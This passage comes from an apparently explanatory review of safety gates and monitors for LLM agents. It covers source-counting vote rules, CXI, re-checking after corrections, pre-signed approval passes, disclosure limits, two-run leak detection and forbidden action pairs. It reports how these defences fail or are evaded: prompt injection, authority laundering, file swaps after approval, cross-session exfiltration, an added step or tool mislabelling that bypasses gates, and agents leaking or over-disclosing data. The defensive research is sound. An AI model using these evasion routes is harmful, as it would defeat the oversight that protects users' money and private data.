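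Zanolini therefore compared ordinary vote counts with a rule that counts evidence sources. Under this rule, a payment goes through only if the checks that approve it have read at least two different sources. In a test planned in advance on new data, the rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote count. Both released about 0.1% of the bad payments. In an earlier pilot, requiring all 12 checks to approve blocked 98.5% of correct payments. Most of the test cases contained attacks, so none of these rates describes ordinary use.

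Another test planned in advance failed. Under one attack, the only checks that still approved correct payments had all read the same source, so no rule over the 12 models could be both safe and live against every attack in the study. Adding a rule engine, which compares a payment's fields with the company's record of the supplier, made a safe and live rule possible against the measured attacks. Persuasive text doesn't affect the engine, though it can still give a wrong result if the supplier record is false.

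Zanolini concedes that when three independent structured records describe a payment, three rule engines would be enough and no language model would be needed. Models are useful when the evidence is an email or a web page, or when the action has no fields to compare. The rule that counts sources also depends on the sources being independent. An attacker who controls two sources can defeat it, and two sources that draw on the same data count as one.

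## Why can an action that both checks allowed still do harm?

An action that both checks allowed can do harm even if nobody has fooled or compromised either check. The action that runs may differ from the one the checks examined, or one check may change it after the other has approved it. The facts behind an approval may change before the action takes effect. Actions that are acceptable alone may also do harm together.

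### Running exactly what the checks approved

Suppose the user asks the assistant to email "report.pdf" to an accountant who isn't on the approved list. The policy check opens the file, finds no personal data and allows the email. The kernel allows it too. Before the email goes out, another program saves last month's payslips under the same file name. The proposal's hash still matches, because the canonical form contains the file's name but not its contents, so the adapter sends the payslips. To prevent this, the canonical form has to include a hash of the contents, and the adapter has to send the same bytes the policy check read.

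Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, extends this idea to everything that determines what an action does. His gate, CXI, requires three kinds of authority for each action:

- *Authority for the fields.* Each value that affects the outcome, such as a recipient or a file path, must come from a source that may set that particular field.
- *Authority for the effect.* If the receiving program will interpret some content, such as a database command, the approval covers the exact result and not just the text.
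- *Authority for the call.* Making the call at all, or repeating it, requires a permission that the gate uses up.

The gate links the three in an *action manifest*, a record that contains hashes of the canonical action and its authorisations, the account the action runs under, the version of the rules and the state of the target system. If any of these changes, the manifest's hash changes and the gate refuses to run the action.

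Authority for fields addresses a problem that Santos-Grueiro calls authority laundering, in which text that should only inform the agent ends up controlling what it does. For example, a coding agent may read a test log to find out which file failed. Trusted code can confirm that the log contains a valid file path and release it only for the "path" field. The word "approved" in the same log can't fill the "approval" field. The agent may quote the log in a comment, but the text counts as untrusted again if another agent later reads the comment.

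Authority for effects matters because the same text can do different things in different places. A patch (a list of changes to code) may be harmless on one version of a program and harmful on another. CXI therefore works out which files the patch would change in a specific version and approves that result. For a shell command, it fixes the arguments, environment variables, working directory and sandbox limits.

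Santos-Grueiro tested CXI and simplified gates that lacked some of these parts on 20 attack cases. CXI stopped all 20. A gate that tracked only where each argument came from stopped 12, one with permissions for each field but no record of used permissions stopped 10, and one with that record but no field check stopped 8. The counts show that the parts stop different attacks, but they don't rank published systems, because he built the simplified gates and chose the cases himself.

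In 400 episodes with coding agents, no action ran without the required authority. The agents completed 231 tasks safely. In 73 episodes the gate couldn't parse the agent's output, in 61 the proposed effect received no authorisation, and in 35 an authorised action ran but the task failed. The absence of unauthorised actions is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the experiment used much the same test as the gate to decide whether an action was authorised. Santos-Grueiro also leaves open whether the code that approves effects approves the right ones. If that code accepts a harmful patch, CXI ensures only that the patch that runs is the one it accepted.

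The approach takes a lot of preparation. The evaluated policies cover 24 kinds of endpoint with 149 fields, 85 of which need protection. An audit of the initial policies found 18 problems, including approvals accepted in ordinary language and content whose effects the policies had missed.

### When a check corrects the action

If the policy check can modify a proposal, the kernel check has to run last. If several checks can make corrections, there may be no order that works, because each correction can affect what another check has already approved.

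Besanson demonstrates this with the purchasing agent described earlier, whose orders pass checks on authority, budget and data quality. The data check can replace a faulty price with a stored one. In one simulated decision, the order was worth 31.06 at the faulty price, so the authority check allowed it under the agent's spending cap of 35.54. The data check then corrected the price, which raised the order's value to 40.02, 4.48 above the cap. If the system relies on the earlier approval, it places an order that the authority check would have refused.

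Conversely, if the faulty price is too high, the authority check may stop an order that would be within the cap at the correct price.

Besanson's remedy is to make the corrections and then run every check again:

1. The data check examines the order and replaces a faulty price.
2. The system recalculates everything that depends on the price, such as the order's value and the expected spending.
3. Every check, including the data check, judges the corrected order, and the strictest verdict applies.

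In the example, the authority check now sees 40.02 and the order goes to a human. Besanson proves that an order which runs under this procedure satisfies every check at that moment, given seven assumptions:

1. Each check always gives the same verdict for the same action, evidence and stored state.
2. The number of corrections is limited.
3. Repeating a data correction changes nothing further.
4. The replacement data passes the data check.
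5. The system recalculates every value that a correction affects.
6. Every relevant check judges the final version.
7. Nothing relevant changes between the final verdicts and the action.

Besanson tested the procedure on 10,164 simulated decisions. Checking only the original orders let through 239 that exceeded the cap after correction. Checking again after correction let none through, even when he repeated the simulation with 30 sets of random choices. He set the caps between the original and corrected values, so the 239 violations don't show how often this happens in real purchasing.

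Corrections can also interfere with each other. Suppose the budget check is allowed to reduce an order to the largest quantity that fits the cost and carbon budgets. In Besanson's example, the agent orders 10 units at a recorded price of 5, but the correct price is 10 and the cost budget is 60.

| | Correct the price first | Adjust the quantity first |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
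| After one correction | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 × 5 = 50, since the order appears to fit |
| After both | 5 × 10 = 50 | 10 × 10 = 100 |

Correcting the price before adjusting the quantity leads to an affordable order of five units, while doing the reverse leads to an order that costs 100, well over the budget. Running all the checks again would stop the larger order, but the agent would buy nothing instead of five units.

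Besanson tried both orders of correction on a grid of 243 combinations of quantity, prices and budgets, and the order changed the result at 86 of them. It also changed the result at 150 of 200 randomly chosen points between the grid values. These counts depend on the ranges he chose, but because the order can change the result, the written policy has to specify it. With three or more kinds of correction, one may make another necessary again, and Besanson doesn't prove that the process would ever end.

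The data check replaces faulty prices with ones it accepted earlier, which can also be wrong. If it once accepted a wrong but plausible price, it may later use that price as a correction. In the daily purchasing simulation, this happened 14.7 times per run on average. Waiting for three consistent prices in a row before trusting a value reduced the average to 0.2, and using the median of the last three reduced it to 1.8.

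The email assistant could avoid most of this by not letting checks rewrite proposals. A check that finds the wrong amount would deny the transfer and return the reason, and the agent would submit a corrected transfer as a new proposal. This adds another round of checking, but both checks then evaluate the same version.

### Approvals that go out of date

On Friday, the assistant gets approval to pay the electrician $400 on Monday. On Sunday, the user revokes the assistant's access using a phone. If the gate relies on Friday's approval or an outdated copy of the revocation bit, it will still allow the payment.

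*ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) examines how to use an approval prepared in advance. An approval service signs a short-lived pass for one exact action. When the action is due, trusted code reconstructs it from the outgoing request, and a local gate compares it with the pass. In a single database transaction, the gate marks the pass as used, deducts the amount from any quota and stores a receipt. Either all three changes happen or none do, so two workers that submit the same pass to this database can't both succeed.

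Wang proves that if the gate admits an action, a full review at the same moment would also have allowed it. The converse doesn't hold, since the gate may refuse an acceptable action whose pass has expired. The proof has six conditions:

- The original approval was sound, and the signed pass is authentic.
- The pass accounts for every fact that could change the decision.
- The trusted code shows the gate the real action and sends exactly that action.
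- The facts are current when the gate checks them.
- The gate's remaining checks are correct.
- The gate records the use of the pass and quota in one durable step.

Wang's software can rely on outdated facts because it compares the pass with a policy version and a revocation number stored in the gate's own database. If the user revokes access on another server and the update hasn't reached the gate, the pass still matches the database. A gate that has lost its connection can't detect that its database is out of date, so it has to refuse the action or risk acting on old information.

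Access can end before the pass expires, so an expiry time doesn't solve this problem. A *lease* adds a promise about what may change while it lasts. For example, the revocation service could promise that no revocation takes effect during a one-minute lease. The gate could then act safely for that minute, but the user might have to wait up to a minute for a revocation to take effect.

Quotas need a single authoritative record. Wang notes that two regional gates with separate databases could each accept a copy of the same pass. If the email assistant's kernel ran in two regions with separate totals, the kernel in each region could allow $1,000 to the same recipient. Both would apply the cap correctly to their own records, but the recipient would get $2,000.

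Even a short wait inside the gate can lead it to accept an expired pass. An earlier version of Wang's gate read the clock before waiting for access to the database, so a pass could expire during the wait and still look valid. He found the mistake in testing and moved the clock reading to after the wait.

A crash can leave the quota reduced without the payment being made. Suppose the kernel deducts $400 from the day's allowance and then crashes before contacting the bank. The electrician hasn't been paid, but resubmitting the pass fails because it has already been used. In Wang's crash tests, the system had to recover the saved request and send it. But if the crash came after the bank received the request, the payment may already have gone through. The kernel should therefore keep the $400 reserved until the bank confirms whether it did, because returning the money to the allowance too early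 could let the agent exceed the cap.

A check at the receiving system helps because that system can verify the facts when the action takes effect. The bank can look up the current balance, refuse a transfer number it has already processed and reject a payment if the user has withdrawn the assistant's access there. In Wang's tests, the receiver was Microsoft's Azure storage service. It created a file only if no file with that name existed, so a repeated request couldn't overwrite the earlier file.

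The receiver also has to verify that the approval is genuine. In Wang's design, the service in front of Azure checks that a receipt matches the pass, but it accepts the receipt from the caller. Anyone who holds the service's access credential could forge one. For the service to check receipts independently, the gate would have to sign them with a key that the agent can't use.

Preparing approvals early makes the last step faster but leaves more time for facts to change. Wang timed 4,800 file uploads. With eight workers, 95% of actions prepared in advance got permission within 10.3 milliseconds of a worker receiving them, compared with 45.4 milliseconds when the worker had to request approval first. But the average time from the start of preparation to confirmation of the upload rose from 131 to 1,577 milliseconds, mostly because prepared actions waited in a queue.

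### Small disclosures that add up

A user may agree to let an assistant share a little of their calendar with a client, but not most of it. If the assistant reveals one more afternoon in each email, every email may seem reasonable, but together they reveal more than the user agreed to share. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *compositional authorisation failure*, in which actions pass their individual checks but together violate a policy that covers the whole task.

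In one experiment, the open model Qwen3-30B did a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose reduced that only to 20 of 60. A guard that tracked total disclosure prevented every failure and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

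The third guard enforced the same limit that defined a failure, so its success shows mainly that it worked as designed. A kernel can apply such a limit to the email assistant the same way it applies the payment cap, as long as it can measure how much each message discloses.

### Violations that no single run reveals

Some violations don't appear in a record of one run, however complete. Suppose a scheduling assistant may tell others when the user is free but may not let the reasons for busy periods influence what it offers. In one run, the busy period is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the free and busy times are the same, but the busy period is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer, viewed alone, is true and acceptable. But if the reason caused the difference, someone who knows the assistant's habits could learn about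 the interview from the slot it offers.

Pandey and colleagues write the rule as a condition on every pair of runs, t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here, low(t) is the task's purpose and other ordinary inputs, and hi(t) is the sensitive information the agent can read. D keeps the part of that information that the purpose allows the agent to use, such as which times are free. What the agent discloses is obs(t), and α keeps the parts that matter to the policy, such as the offered slot. Two runs with the same permitted information must therefore lead to the same disclosure. Schneider's result implies that a monitor that follows a single run cannot enforce this rule.

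A monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this rule (the paper's Theorem 3). A run always agrees with itself, so any run considered alone obeys the rule. Any alarm about a single run would be false, so a monitor that never raises false alarms can't raise any alarm at all. A more capable language model doesn't change this, because the information needed to detect a violation is in the other run.

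The result depends heavily on forbidding false alarms. A gate could prevent the leak by blocking every offer after the assistant has read the reasons for busy periods, but this would also stop harmless scheduling. The theorem also doesn't apply if the assistant writes "you have a job interview at ten", because that one message reveals the violation.

Pandey and colleagues showed the steps of such runs to nine language models, one action at a time. In 30 trials each, eight models never blocked a step. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in three trials, but also in one of 30 harmless trials. All nine consistently blocked an obvious violation, an injected instruction to forward data to an outsider. When the models could compare both runs, eight detected the hidden dependence in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17.

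Two different offers aren't always evidence of a leak, because an assistant that chooses among free slots at random will sometimes offer different ones anyway. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs can establish with certainty whether an arbitrary random agent's choices depend on the hidden information. An auditor can only gather statistical evidence, by running the agent many times with the permitted information fixed and the hidden reasons changed.

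A test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no leak in 80 runs, which is consistent with a true leak rate of up to 3.7%. An earlier analysis had reported a leak, but the slots offered were identical in both versions, and α, the program that extracted the results, had counted a word that differed between them. A poor choice of α can therefore produce a difference that has nothing to do with the policy.

Pandey and colleagues also considered six published designs for guarding agents and found that none compares two runs. They judged the designs from their descriptions and didn't run the software.

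Preventing a leak can be simpler than detecting it. A small trusted program could remove the reasons from the calendar and give the agent only the free and busy times. The agent's offers then can't depend on the reasons unless it learns them elsewhere. But the agent also loses information it could have used, such as which meetings are easy to move.

### Listing forbidden combinations

Other harmful combinations can be detected within a single run. An assistant may need permission to read confidential documents and permission to email outsiders, but with both it can send a confidential document to a stranger. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gate that records which types of action an agent has taken during a session and checks whether each new action would complete a forbidden pair. After the agent has read a confidential document, the gate blocks it from emailing outsiders.

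Muruaga's composition theorem states that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a prohibited outcome if every such outcome needs at least one pair on the list. Suppose a sequence did produce one. It would have to include both actions of a forbidden pair, but when the agent proposed the second, the gate would already have recorded the first and would have refused. The theorem has three conditions:

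- *The list is complete.* It contains at least one necessary pair for every prohibited outcome.
- *The gate admits actions one at a time.* Otherwise, one sub-agent could propose reading a document while another proposes an external email, and each could pass before the gate records the other.
- *The list stays fixed during the session.* A task that requires a forbidden pair, such as emailing a particular report to a client, can lift the ban before the session starts. The theorem then covers only the remaining pairs.

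Completeness is the most demanding of these, and Muruaga measured the effect of leaving one pair off the list. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of injection attacks, the full list blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks, but 39.9% of them succeeded after he removed a single pair. Even with the full list, 60.4% of the benchmark's other attacks succeeded because they did harm with a single permitted action, which a list of combinations can't block.

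Some attacks avoid forbidden pairs by adding a step. An agent can read a confidential document, copy it into a new file and send that file through an internal channel, without using any pair on the list. Muruaga's gate can also forbid longer ordered sequences, which blocks this attack, but someone has to think of each sequence in advance. His measure of a list's completeness counts only the prohibited outcomes that the list's writer has already identified.

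The gate also relies on classifying tools correctly. On a second benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because the classifier had labelled two kinds of data-export tool as write tools. With the right label, a pair already on the list would have stopped these attacks.

Muruaga then tested the gate on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if an attacker controlled the model. In the four task areas, between 75% and 100% of data-stealing attacks succeeded without the gate, and none succeeded with it. Across all attack types, 18 of the 609 combinations of task and attack still succeeded with the gate. In 14 of these, the attack used a type of action that the task needed, and in the other four, the list lacked the pair "read, then delete". In separate runs, the gate reduced the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points when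 a simulated human could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the gate denied them.

A list of forbidden action pairs can't distinguish the scheduling leak from ordinary scheduling, because both involve reading the calendar and sending an offer. Forbidding that pair would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the assistant from scheduling anything.

The gate's history also ends with the session. In one of Muruaga's own attacks, the agent read confidential data in one session and sent it in another, and the gate allowed both actions. An operator could keep the history across sessions, but if it were permanent, an assistant that had once read a confidential document could never email an outsider again. It would be more practical to label the data itself, as Tether does, so that the ban applies only to messages that contain the confidential material.
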